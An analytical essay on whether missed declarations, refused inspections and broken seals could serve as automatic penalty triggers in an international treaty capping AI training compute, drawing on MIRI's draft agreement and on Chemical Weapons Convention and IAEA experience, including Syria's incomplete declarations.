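# Missed declarations and refused inspections as automatic triggers in an AI treaty

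## Limits, declarations, inspections and seals in a treaty on AI

Arms-control treaties usually set a limit and require each party to let the others check that it complies. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons and obliges each member state to declare its relevant chemical plants and let inspectors into them. A treaty limiting the development of artificial intelligence would probably work the same way. States would accept a ceiling on the computing power that anyone on their territory may use to train an AI system. They would also have to declare their large data centres, admit inspectors, and leave the inspectors' cameras and seals in place.

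It is much easier to show that a state missed the deadline for its annual report than that it exceeded the ceiling, which could take months of argument over technical evidence. The supporting duties are therefore attractive as automatic triggers, and the treaty could penalize a missed report or a refused inspection without a vote. Whether it should depends on how reliably anyone can establish such failures and how much they reveal about the conduct the treaty exists to prevent.

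### Diplomacy up to December 2026

No treaty caps AI training or opens data centres to foreign inspectors. The United States and China have a dialogue, which they agreed on in September 2026 when President Xi visited the White House. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, Axios, 2026) reported that it was due to meet by November. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda on 10 November. The two sides would exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and they would have a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Nothing on the agenda limits training. The alert channel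 comes closest to a reporting duty, but whether an incident counts as serious is a matter of opinion.

The leaders' latest meeting was in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would also "do some joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no further detail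 on what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would start. The promise is in tension with Trump's declared opposition, which VOA quotes, to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

Press coverage up to early December mentions no separate session of the dialogue. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI while it keeps talking to Washington, as a foreign ministry spokesperson reiterated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). On 3 December, six American companies accepted safety milestones with set dates under a voluntary accord that binds no state, covered in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

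Treaty language on training limits and inspections exists only in drafts from outside government. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, is a good source of worked examples because its fifteen articles include specific numbers. The draft would ban developing artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), training runs above a set size, and research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the ban harder to verify.

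### What the treaty would limit

An AI model gets its abilities from training, in which computers work through a body of data and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights. The usual measure of a training run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

Computing power is convenient to limit because it depends on hardware, whereas algorithms and model weights spread easily. The largest models need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which come from a handful of firms. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC fabricates them on machines that only ASML makes, as MIRI's *Summary* of the draft notes.

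Under the draft, a training run below 10²² FLOP would need no permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the state would have to report the run, inspectors would have to approve it, and an international body would monitor it. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the run would be illegal. For post-training, the further training that developers give a model after its main run, the ban would begin at 10²³ FLOP. These limits are strict enough that a developer could not lawfully repeat the runs behind two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which Scher and colleagues estimate at about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They describe their numbers as best guesses that would need further study.

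The draft also limits where chips may be. Any cluster with more computing capacity than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a monitored facility. An H100 performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At half their peak speed, sixteen H100s would need about four years to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴ FLOP, but only two weeks to reach 10²². A thousand would reach the prohibited level in a little over three weeks. A cluster small enough to escape the rule is therefore too slow for a banned run on any useful timescale, but fast enough for a run that the state ought to report. Linking many small clusters over a network could get around the rule, so the draft also restricts research into distributed training.

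### Why outsiders struggle to see a breach

Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether a data centre is training an AI model, because the building looks much the same from outside whatever its chips are computing. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an existing one (inference). Monitoring in MIRI's plan starts with telling these two uses apart, and Scher and colleagues think inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the machines to do this. Remote methods, which use evidence produced by the chip to show what it has been running, are at an early stage, and an owner could get round some of them by not updating the chip's firmware.

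The largest training runs fill data centres that nobody could hide for long, but a run just over 10²⁴ FLOP would be easier to hide. The thousand H100s in the example above would draw between one and two megawatts, an unremarkable load for an industrial building.

Inspectors cannot check chips they cannot find, and the world already holds a large stock of AI chips whose owners never had to register them. Scher and colleagues doubted in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities existed, but they expect Washington and Beijing each to assume that the other is hiding chips. They propose pooling supply-chain records, power consumption data, whistleblowers' reports and national intelligence. Any one of these would prove little alone. Even if inspectors find a data centre, they may not know whose run it is hosting. Chinese entities can rent computing power in overseas data centres, AsiaOne notes,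 and the US Commerce Department moved in November 2026 to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips there.

A finished model's weights do not record how many operations were used to train it, so an unexpectedly capable model could be the product of an illegal training run or of a better algorithm. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that algorithmic improvements have cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. To keep the same assurance, the cluster size that triggers monitoring would have to shrink at the same pace, from sixteen H100s to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold by itself. The threefold figure is an average over past language models and may not hold,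 and the draft restricts research partly to prevent progress from continuing at that rate.

### Declaring, admitting, leaving alone

Three duties make up for some of what outsiders cannot see.

A *declaration* is a state's formal report of the sites, equipment or activities that the treaty covers. States send declarations to the *verifying body*, the organisation that also sends inspectors, which MIRI's draft calls the Coalition Technical Body. Under the draft, a state would have to send that body a report on each training run above 10²² FLOP, with the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP, and filings have deadlines. Declarations are useful mainly because analysts can compare them with what they find. If an analyst finds a hall containing two thousand AI chips and states declare nothing, the hall could have any purpose, and its owner will have an innocent explanation. If states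 must declare every such site, the analyst only has to check whether the hall is on the list.

The state must *admit inspectors* to check that its declared list is accurate. They can count chips, read serial numbers, examine logs and watch a run in progress. In MIRI's outline, American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve any run in the monitored band. A party could also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site it suspects.

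What inspectors verify may change after they leave, so there is also a duty not to tamper with seals and monitors. A seal is a tag, wire or enclosure that nobody can open without leaving a mark. A monitor is a camera, sensor or counter that keeps recording between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, increasingly uses cameras and sensors that run around the clock, and MIRI cites this as a precedent. Large-scale AI training spreads one computation over many chips that must constantly exchange data, and the draft would let the verifying body restrict the bandwidth between them. In a data centre, a seal might therefore cover the network ports, and a broken seal would be evidence that someone had reconnected the machines.

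### Two kinds of breach

A state commits a *substantive breach* when it does what the treaty forbids, and a *procedural breach* when it fails to make declarations, admit inspectors or leave seals intact. These procedural duties exist so that others can check compliance. States are responsible for both kinds of breach, even though companies do most of the training, because a party to a treaty like MIRI's promises to prevent banned training runs throughout its jurisdiction.

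Whether a training run breaches the treaty can depend on whether it was reported. If a company trains a new model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, there is no breach as long as its government has reported the run and the inspectors have approved it. If the government does not report the run, it commits a procedural breach. Training the model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be a substantive breach even if the government reported it.

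The cluster rule is harder to classify. MIRI's draft forbids large clusters outside monitored facilities, so an unmonitored cluster is a substantive breach by the definition above. But sixteen or twenty chips in a basement endanger nobody by themselves. The rule exists so that inspectors can find the chips, which makes its purpose closer to that of a declaration. By forbidding the things that make cheating possible, treaty drafters can let inspectors establish a breach from what is in a room, without having to determine what the chips computed.

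A *trigger* is an event that sets a consequence in motion under the treaty. An *automatic consequence* follows from the trigger without a new political decision, because the parties agreed to it when they signed. For example, a clause might stop chip exports to a state on the thirty-first day after that state misses a declaration. The missed declaration is the trigger, and the halt in exports is the automatic consequence.

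Someone must still record that the trigger has occurred, and the parties can leave that to a technical office only if it requires no political judgement. Otherwise the dispute they hoped to avoid over the penalty will happen earlier, over whether the trigger occurred. In MIRI's draft, the top body is an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, which acts by unanimous consensus and decides how to respond to a confirmed violation. This appears to let either country block a finding against itself.

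### When is a breach mechanically checkable?

Four conditions separate a breach that a technical office could simply record from one that its governing council would have to argue about.

1. The treaty fixes the duty by a date or by an identifiable object, such as a building, a serial number or a seal.
2. The verifying body observes the failure itself, without relying on a rival state's intelligence or on the accused state's own account.
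3. Nobody has to judge why the failure happened or how much it matters.
4. If the state denies the failure, the existing record is enough to settle the dispute.

Suppose a treaty requires every party to send the verifying body a list of its large chip clusters by 31 March each year, and one list never arrives. The missing list meets all four conditions for an automatic trigger. The treaty sets the deadline. The verifying body can see from its own register that the list is missing, without satellites or informants. The list is missing whether a ministry lost the file or is concealing a data centre. If the state insists that it sent the list, the transmission logs or the receipt it should hold will settle the dispute.

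It does so because of how the clause is worded, and small changes would undo this. If only states with large clusters had to file, a state's silence might mean that it had nothing to report, and the body would have to discover a cluster before it could call the filing missing. Requiring every party to file, even if only to declare that it has none, removes the doubt. Any report that falls due when something happens has a similar weakness. MIRI's draft requires a report for each run above 10²² FLOP, and a body that doesn't know about a run cannot notice that its report is missing. An exception for states with a good reason for delay would require the judgement that the third condition excludes.

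Suppose one party accuses another of having trained a model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit in MIRI's draft. Although the limit is a number, the parties must still agree on what counts towards it, including whether to count abandoned attempts or the computing used to generate training data. Post-training has a lower ceiling, which gives a state a reason to argue about where the main run ended. The verifying body may also update the thresholds as the technology changes, and its Director-General may alter key ones in an emergency for up to thirty days without the Council's approval.

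Observation is the larger problem, because no meter shows how much computation a run has used. An outside analyst who has found the chips must multiply their number by their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed they actually reached, and that share is largely guesswork from a distance. A thousand H100s working for thirty days would be within the legal limit at 30 per cent of peak, when they perform about 0.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but would exceed it at 60 per cent, when they perform about 1.6 × 10²⁴.

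Deciding how to treat a run over the limit also requires judgement. An engineer's error might put a run 2 per cent over, and few governments would want to treat that like a secret project. The verifying body may authorise some specialised runs for narrow safety or medical purposes, so the accused state can claim that its run was of that type. Most of the records are on the accused state's own servers, and an accuser relying on intelligence may prefer to lose the argument rather than expose its source.

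A breach of the limit would be much easier to establish if the run took place inside a monitored facility. The verifying body would have received the code and the estimated total in advance, could ask for data on the model at set checkpoints, and could pause the run if the findings alarmed it. It would see a breach as it happened and build the record for settling any later dispute. Negotiators would still need to agree on the counting rules, which they could write into an annex. But all this depends on the state having declared the facility, let the inspectors in and left their equipment running.

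## Missed, late, incomplete and false declarations

Inspectors rely mostly on host states to tell them about facilities, and a state can fail to do so in four ways. A declaration is *missed* if the state never sends it, *late* if the state sends it after the deadline, *incomplete* if the state sends it on time but leaves out something the treaty covers, and *false* if the state knowingly leaves something out or misstates it.

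The office that receives declarations can tell from its own records that one is missing or late, as with the list due on 31 March. Just after the deadline, a missing declaration looks the same as a late one. A treaty that punishes missing declarations more heavily than late ones therefore needs a second date, after which a late declaration counts as missing.

An incomplete declaration usually looks complete. A clerk can spot a blank field or a site without an address and send the form back, but cannot tell from the form that the state has left out a whole site, so somebody has to find it by other means. Once inspectors have found the site, the omission is easy to certify by checking the list.

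Whether a declaration is false, rather than just incomplete, depends on what officials knew. Suppose two governments each leave one data centre off their lists, one because it is hiding the building and the other because the owner never told the ministry. Both lists have the same kind of omission, and the accused governments hold most of the evidence that would distinguish the two cases, such as orders, emails and the memories of officials. No clerk could certify that a declaration is false, and an investigator may need a defector or a change of government to prove it.

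### How often states file late

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, publishes the date each state filed its declaration. States with relevant chemical activity must report by 31 March each year what they did the year before. According to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), 90 states eventually reported some activity for 2024. Of these, 69 met the deadline and 21 (23 per cent) missed it.

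The proportion was the same for 2023, when 20 of 88 were late. The OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) gives the count back to 1997. The count peaked at 48 late filers for 2003, fell to 8 for 2018, and rose to 28 for 2019, whose declarations were due in the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic. In November 2007 the OPCW's Executive Council asked all parties to file on time and told the staff to remind them. Between 34 and 44 states were still late for each of the next five years. These figures understate lateness, because the OPCW counts a whole declaration as on time if one section arrives by the deadline.

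A trigger tied to the 2025 deadline would have fired 21 times. Belgium, Iraq and Latvia filed on 1 April, one day late. Kuwait filed on 30 March 2026, 364 days late. The Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, which help show which of the 21 states had an industry worth worrying about. Schedule 1 contains warfare agents such as sarin, and their closest ingredients. Schedule 2 contains chemicals with limited civilian uses that could also serve weapons, and Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk. States must also report many ordinary chemical plants, and national totals for some of the listed chemicals.

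| What the late state reported for 2024 | Up to 30 days late | More than 30 days late |
|---|---|---|
| Sites for Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals | 4: Belgium, Denmark, Ireland, Singapore | 2: Kuwait, Serbia |
| Ordinary chemical plants, but no such sites | 6: Iraq, Jordan, Latvia, Lithuania, Oman, Viet Nam | 3: Ecuador, Indonesia, Myanmar |
| National totals only | 0 | 6: Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Guatemala, Nigeria, Tunisia, Turkmenistan |

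Fifteen of the 21 states (71 per cent) had some relevant industry, and six (29 per cent) had the sensitive sites that inspectors care about most. A *cure period* gives a state a fixed time to repair a breach before the consequence applies. A 30-day cure period would have spared four of the six states with sensitive sites but none of the six that had only totals to report. Most of the states left on the list would have had little or nothing to inspect.

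States with larger industries seem to file more reliably. Each autumn, states with Schedule 2 or 3 plants must forecast the coming year's activity. For 2026, 37 states did so and two were late, Türkiye by three days and Belgium by four. Belgium had also sent its Schedule 1 forecast about a month late, so it missed three deadlines in 2025. A rule that grew harsher with each missed deadline would have singled out Belgium, which nobody accuses of making chemical weapons. A government with something to hide has good reason to file on time. Russia, which the United States had sanctioned over the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, filed its annual declaration on 11 March, twenty days early.

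The number of states that fail to file at all is harder to find. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) counts 193 OPCW member states. For 2024, 90 declared activity and 11 sent a "nil" return confirming they had none, which leaves about 92 that sent nothing. Most of these probably had nothing to report, but nil returns are voluntary, so the OPCW cannot tell from its files which states had nothing to declare and which failed to declare. According to the OPCW's *Status Report* of June 2025, its staff had to write to eight states that had declared activity for 2023 and then sent nothing, to ask whether they still had anything to declare. In March 2026, Kazakhstan, Malta and Syria, which had declared for 2023, were still missing from the list for 2024. Kazakhstan's declaration for 2023 had included a Schedule 3 plant. Only the initial declaration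 is required of every member regardless of its industry, and the OPCW could identify the one state that had not filed it, Tonga.

The first figures for 2025 show why a clerk would find it hard to take a state's reasons into account. By 31 March 2026 the OPCW had received declarations of activity from 66 states. Iran and the United Arab Emirates, which had both declared on time a year earlier, were not among them. A conflict in the region had by then put OPCW visits to Syria on hold, as a UN official told the Security Council that month in Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). The conflict may explain the two missing declarations, but Colombia and Georgia had also declared on time a year earlier and were also missing. The Executive Council invites states to give warning if they expect trouble, and Ireland, Nigeria and Singapore did so for 2025. All three had been late for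 2024 as well. An automatic rule could ignore such warnings or grant a fixed number of extra days for them, but it could not judge whether they were justified.

The IAEA's detailed yearly report on safeguards has restricted circulation, so there is no comparable public table of late nuclear filings.

### Correct and complete

The IAEA checks every nuclear declaration for correctness and completeness. A declaration is *correct* if the material at the declared sites matches what the state reported, and *complete* if the state has left nothing out. Neither test depends on intent, so inspectors do not have to determine what officials knew.

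Inspectors can check whether a declaration is correct by using scales, radiation detectors and the operator's ledgers at the sites it lists. To check whether it is complete, they have to look beyond what it lists. The IAEA learned this in Iraq, where inspectors regularly visited declared nuclear sites while the government ran a secret enrichment programme that came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that the IAEA has offered to states since 1997, gives inspectors more information and wider access so that they can search for undeclared work. In its yearly conclusions, the IAEA may find that all nuclear material in a state with the protocol in force remained in peaceful use. For a state with only an ordinary comprehensive safeguards agreement, its conclusion covers only the declared material.

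At a registered data centre, inspectors could test a declaration's correctness by counting chips. If the register lists 8,000 chips and inspectors find 7,400, they can certify the difference on the spot, provided the state lets them in. But counting every chip at every registered site would not reveal an unregistered one. In the cases that Wasil and colleagues review, the information about undeclared activity came from outsiders. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and defectors revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme. The US government's *Condition (10)(C) Report*, its yearly assessment of compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, likewise draws on American intelligence as well as other parties' declarations. An automatic trigger could not rest on evidence from opposition groups, defectors or national intelligence.

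### Syria's declaration

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after a chemical attack near Damascus had killed more than a thousand people, by US intelligence's count, and the United States had threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. The OPCW (2026) confirmed in its January report that an international operation destroyed the chemicals that left the country in 2014, and repeated in May that inspectors had verified the destruction of all 27 facilities. This work covered only what Syria had declared.

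Syria's chemical weapons declaration was incomplete. From 2014, OPCW staff pursued gaps and inconsistencies in it, and Syria amended it repeatedly. Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog* reports that in 2023 the OPCW still could not consider the declaration accurate and complete. The amendments alone could not show whether Syria had lost records in its civil war and was correcting mistakes as it found them, or was conceding only what inspectors had already worked out, though both were plausible.

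Members did suspend Syria's voting rights in 2021, but this required a vote and came after findings that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine, according to Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*. Syria's declaration had been defective for seven years, but that alone had not led members to suspend its rights.

The evidence came after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. OPCW teams collected roughly 6,000 documents from sites they visited in 2025, and in January 2026 the new authorities handed over 34 sealed boxes holding more than 50,000 pages. The OPCW (2026) reported in March that Syria might have been required to declare at least two of the sites. On 26 May it disclosed that its staff and the Syrian authorities had found a cache of undeclared weapons (Arab News, *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons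 means for Syria*, 2026). In June Syria added a production facility, two storage facilities and a stock of munitions to its declaration. Its foreign minister, Asaad al-Shaibani, said that "the deposed regime had concealed" them. He has an obvious interest in blaming his predecessors, but the munitions exist, and inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August.

It therefore took thirteen years and a revolution to show that the declaration was false as well as incomplete, and it may still be incomplete. Al-Shaibani said in October that nobody had yet established the programme's full extent and that landmines, damaged buildings and missing records stood in the way. The OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, praised Syria's cooperation in November (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*).

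An automatic penalty for incomplete declarations would have worked badly in Syria. For about eighteen months after Assad's fall, the declaration on file was one that the new government had not written and could not yet correct. Its correction in June would then have served as proof of the breach. A state that expects a penalty for each omission it admits has a reason to stop admitting them. The only fault that a clerk could have certified under Assad in 2024 was a late filing. His government sent its routine industrial declaration for 2023 on 8 May 2024, 39 days late. That declaration contained only national totals and had no bearing on the hidden bombs.

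### The filing duties in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft would create four main filing duties. It defines a *covered chip cluster* as a group of chips above the sixteen-H100 limit, in one place or on one fast network.

| Duty in the draft | What a clerk could certify | What would need an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Send a register of covered clusters within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force | That the register arrived by day 120 and gives a location, chip type, quantity and network links for every cluster listed | Whether the state left out a cluster |
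| Update the register at least every 90 days | That the update arrived, and that its changes agree with the transfer notices and destruction certificates | Whether chips changed hands without paperwork, or whether someone has assembled a new cluster from loose chips |
| Give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips | That a shipment which inspectors recorded had a notice dated at least 14 days earlier | Whether there were shipments that nobody recorded, and whether an "emergency" move really was one |
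| Report any training run above 10²² FLOP before it begins | That the report on a run in a monitored facility came before the start time in the monitoring logs | Whether a run took place anywhere else, and whether the FLOP estimate was honest |

The register and the notices are more useful together because a clerk can check one against the other. Suppose a state lists 40,000 chips in one register, then over the next 90 days gives notice that 5,000 will arrive and 2,000 will leave. The next register should list 43,000. If it lists 42,400, a clerk can certify from the state's own filings that 600 chips are unaccounted for. The state could not explain the gap by saying it had scrapped the chips, because Scher and colleagues would count a broken chip as a working one until the verifying body certified its destruction. When chips cross a border, the clerk can also compare the sender's figures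 with the recipient's. These checks catch careless lies about registered chips but can't detect chips that were never declared.

The register clause combines timeliness, which a clerk can check, with accuracy, which needs an investigator. Scher and colleagues would require an "updated and accurate" register every 90 days, so a register filed on time that omitted a cluster would technically breach the duty. If missing the deadline automatically triggered a penalty, any party that wanted to block or provoke the penalty could dispute the register's accuracy. Separate duties to file on time and to file accurately would avoid this. The draft should also state that "each Party", which must send updates, includes countries with no covered clusters.

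Quarterly updates would also produce many small breaches. At the OPCW's late-filing rate of 23 per cent, 90 filing states would produce about 21 late registers each quarter, or more than 80 a year. If only 37 states had to file and 5 per cent were late, as with the OPCW's forecasts for 2026, there would be about eight a year. The higher figure may be the better guide, because the threshold is low. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would qualify, and many universities could own that much.

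Some reporting deadlines run from an event that only the state can see. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, Britain must declare newly found chemical weapons within 180 days of discovery, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025*. Nobody outside the government can easily check when the 180 days began. MIRI's draft requires a state that discovers an unauthorised training run on its territory to report and halt it, but sets no number of days, so a clerk could not certify a breach.

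Omissions would be easiest to catch for the largest data centres. Scher and colleagues expect that intelligence services could find sites with about 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and think that clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. They mention a staged alternative in which states would declare sites above 100,000 chips within the first ten days and those above 10,000 within the next thirty. Other governments would already know about most such sites, so an omission would be almost as obvious as a missing form. States could most safely omit smaller clusters, for which the register is most needed.

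### A register that arrives on time and leaves out a cluster

Suppose a state sends its first register on time, on day 117. The register lists six data centres with 30,000 H100s in total but omits a seventh site, a rented hall with 1,000 chips. Every field is filled in, and a clerk who checks the date, addresses and serial numbers finds no duplicates and records that the state has met its duty. A neighbouring state sends a full and honest register on day 123, after the deadline. An automatic penalty for lateness would apply only to the neighbour.

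The verifying body then compares the register with chip makers' sales records, which show that buyers in the first state bought 32,500 H100s, 2,500 more than the register lists. This gap proves very little, because some of the chips may sit in clusters too small to register, and some owners may have sold theirs abroad or thrown them away before the treaty began. The thousand hidden chips make up less than half of a gap that could have an innocent explanation. A thousand H100s need only about 23 days for a run at the prohibited level, so the hall can complete three such runs and most of a fourth before the next register is due.

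On day 170, after a tip from a technician, inspectors enter the hall, count the chips and compare the serial numbers with the register. A clerk can establish the violation from these findings. A thousand chips in one building are a covered cluster on any reading of the treaty, and this cluster is not on the register. Claiming that the chips arrived last week would not excuse the state, because it would have had to give notice fourteen days before the move. The state either omitted the chips from the register or moved them without notice, and the treaty could attach the same consequence to both.

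A workable trigger would therefore be a covered cluster that inspectors have counted but that appears in neither the register nor the notices. This would avoid the word "false". A government may truthfully object that the owner never told the ministry, but the draft obliges each state to ensure that all its covered clusters are in declared facilities, so the excuse need not matter. Scher and colleagues' definitions similarly count unauthorised development that breaks the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. The drawback of such a rule is that an honest government would bear the consequences of a company's dishonesty.

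Negotiators would also have to decide what happens if the state adds the hall to its register on day 150, before anyone has asked about it. After the Syrian experience, they might want to let such a correction pass without penalty. But by then the hall would have been running for 33 days since the first register, long enough to finish a run at the prohibited level. The state could then declare a thousand idle chips and invite the inspectors in.

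## Refused, delayed and restricted inspections

A host government that has promised to admit inspectors can still hinder them at every stage, because it issues their visas, drives them to the site and controls entry to it.

### Refusal, delay, partial access and managed access

A host *refuses* an inspection if it keeps inspectors out of a site they have a right to enter. It *delays* one if it lets them in after the deadline. It gives *partial access* if it lets them in but withholds something they have a right to see. Under *managed access*, which is lawful, the host may cover equipment or close off rooms as long as it answers the inspectors' question by other means.

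A refusal is easy to record, because inspectors kept outside a site can log the time when the deadline passes. The host may still claim that it owed no access, perhaps because the request was improper or the treaty did not cover the site. A delay is just as easy to time, but hosts usually give a reason, which may be a good one. An inspector facing a covered rack of equipment may be unable to tell partial access from managed access. The difference depends on whether the host's other evidence was good enough, and governments could argue about that for months.

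*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) describes how Syria delayed and restricted a visit in 2017. The OPCW's Executive Council had ordered inspections twice a year at the Barzah research centre near Damascus. On 19 January the OPCW gave notice of a visit on 29 January. Two days before the team was due to deploy, Syria asked to postpone because of security concerns, and inspectors did not get in until 25 February. They reported that they had not inspected all areas, but did not explain why. Syria was at war, so its concern may have been genuine, but the five weeks between notice and entry were also long enough to move gas cylinders out of a building.

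### Routine visits and challenge inspections

A routine inspection covers a site the state has declared, so the state has little basis for objecting to the choice. For plants that handle Schedule 1 chemicals, the OPCW gives at least 24 hours' notice, according to India's National Authority CWC (2024), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention there. The host may spend up to three hours briefing the team, which then has a right to unimpeded access to the plant, within its mandate and any agreement covering the site. India received 27 such inspections in 2013 and 22 in 2023.

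A refused routine visit is almost as easy to certify as a missing declaration, but the refusal may come from a plant manager acting against the government's wishes. According to India's National Authority CWC, refusing, delaying or obstructing an inspection is a criminal offence in India, but a prosecution takes longer than an inspection. A trigger aimed at states could give the government a fixed period, such as 48 hours, to get the inspectors in.

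In a challenge inspection, the host may never have declared the site and may say there was nothing to declare. It can argue that the evidence is thin, or that the accusing state wants to look inside a military base. The IAEA's nearest equivalent is the special inspection, which North Korea refused in 1993. Drafters have to decide who rules on such objections and how long the host may keep inspectors out in the meantime.

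### The Chemical Weapons Convention's clock

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* gives every member the right to request an inspection anywhere on another member's territory. Its *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets the timetable for these inspections.

1. The requesting state sends the OPCW's Director-General and Executive Council the location, the suspected breach and the information behind the suspicion. The Director-General has to acknowledge receipt within an hour.
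2. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which it may do only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the Convention's scope.
3. The Director-General tells the host which site the team will visit, at least 12 hours before the team reaches the country.
4. The host has 24 hours from the team's arrival to accept the perimeter that the requesting state has drawn around the site, or to propose another that encloses it. Within 36 hours of arrival it must bring the team to one perimeter or the other.
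5. If they disagree, the host and the team can negotiate at the site for up to 72 hours, after which the host's perimeter stands.
6. The host must give access inside the perimeter originally requested within 108 hours of the team's arrival, whichever side won the argument over the boundary.
7. The inspection may last 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees.

A host that uses all the time it is allowed can therefore keep inspectors out for four and a half days after they arrive, or five days after the shortest permitted notice. It has less time at plants it has declared under the Convention's rules for industry, where it must bring the team to the perimeter within 24 hours and let the inspectors in after a briefing of no more than three hours.

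The host must begin recording vehicles leaving the site within 12 hours of the team's arrival, and inspectors take over when they reach the perimeter. They can inspect departing vehicles, subject to managed access, but not people on foot or in their own cars.

The Council can stop an inspection only if 31 of its 41 members, a three-quarters majority, vote against it within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. If both sit on the Council, nine other members can ensure the inspection goes ahead by withholding their votes. The Convention therefore makes the start of an inspection almost automatic.

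How much the inspectors see is less certain. The host must allow the greatest degree of access it can, but it may protect national security and take account of constitutional limits on searches. It may remove papers, shroud equipment, log off computers, or ask inspectors to choose a sample of buildings at random. If it withholds anything, it must make "every reasonable effort" to resolve the suspicion in another way, for instance by lifting part of a shroud or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. Applying that standard takes judgment, unlike checking whether a deadline was met. The inspectors assess the host's cooperation in their report, and the Council then decides whether a breach has occurred and whether the request was abusive.

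### Why no state has used it

No member has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members have instead sent the OPCW on missions with mandates written for each case, in Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Germany, Malaysia and Britain.

Experts had worried for years that challenge inspections were not being used. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker 2002) reports on a workshop held five years after the Convention took effect. By then the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the Convention but had never requested an inspection. Tucker expected political considerations, the need to protect intelligence sources and the fear of a retaliatory inspection to influence any request.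 An accuser also risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing.

In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed Barzah and two other Syrian sites, a week after a chlorine attack on Douma. Greengarden argues the allies should have requested a challenge inspection. OPCW inspectors had reported no sign of a violation on their two previous visits to Barzah, so either the allies knew something the inspectors did not or they had chosen a doubtful target. An inspection might have helped show which was true, though Syria's handling of the 2017 visit gave the allies some reason to expect obstruction.

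Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, argue that states don't request challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspect. They give no figures, but the claim fits Syria, which Russia backed. For an AI treaty, they propose that unusual patterns in computing should trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. Much would depend on what counted as unusual. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would be difficult to tell what chips are doing from outside measures such as power consumption if the owner is trying to deceive.

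A state can also slow an inspection by failing to make arrangements in advance. Members of the Convention must tell the OPCW which airports or border crossings inspectors may use, and must give inspectors two-year visas. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not designated a point of entry, and 20 had given no usable information about visas. These duties are easy to check, unlike a duty to make a reasonable effort. An AI treaty could enforce such duties before a crisis, so that a host could not use missing paperwork to delay inspectors during one.

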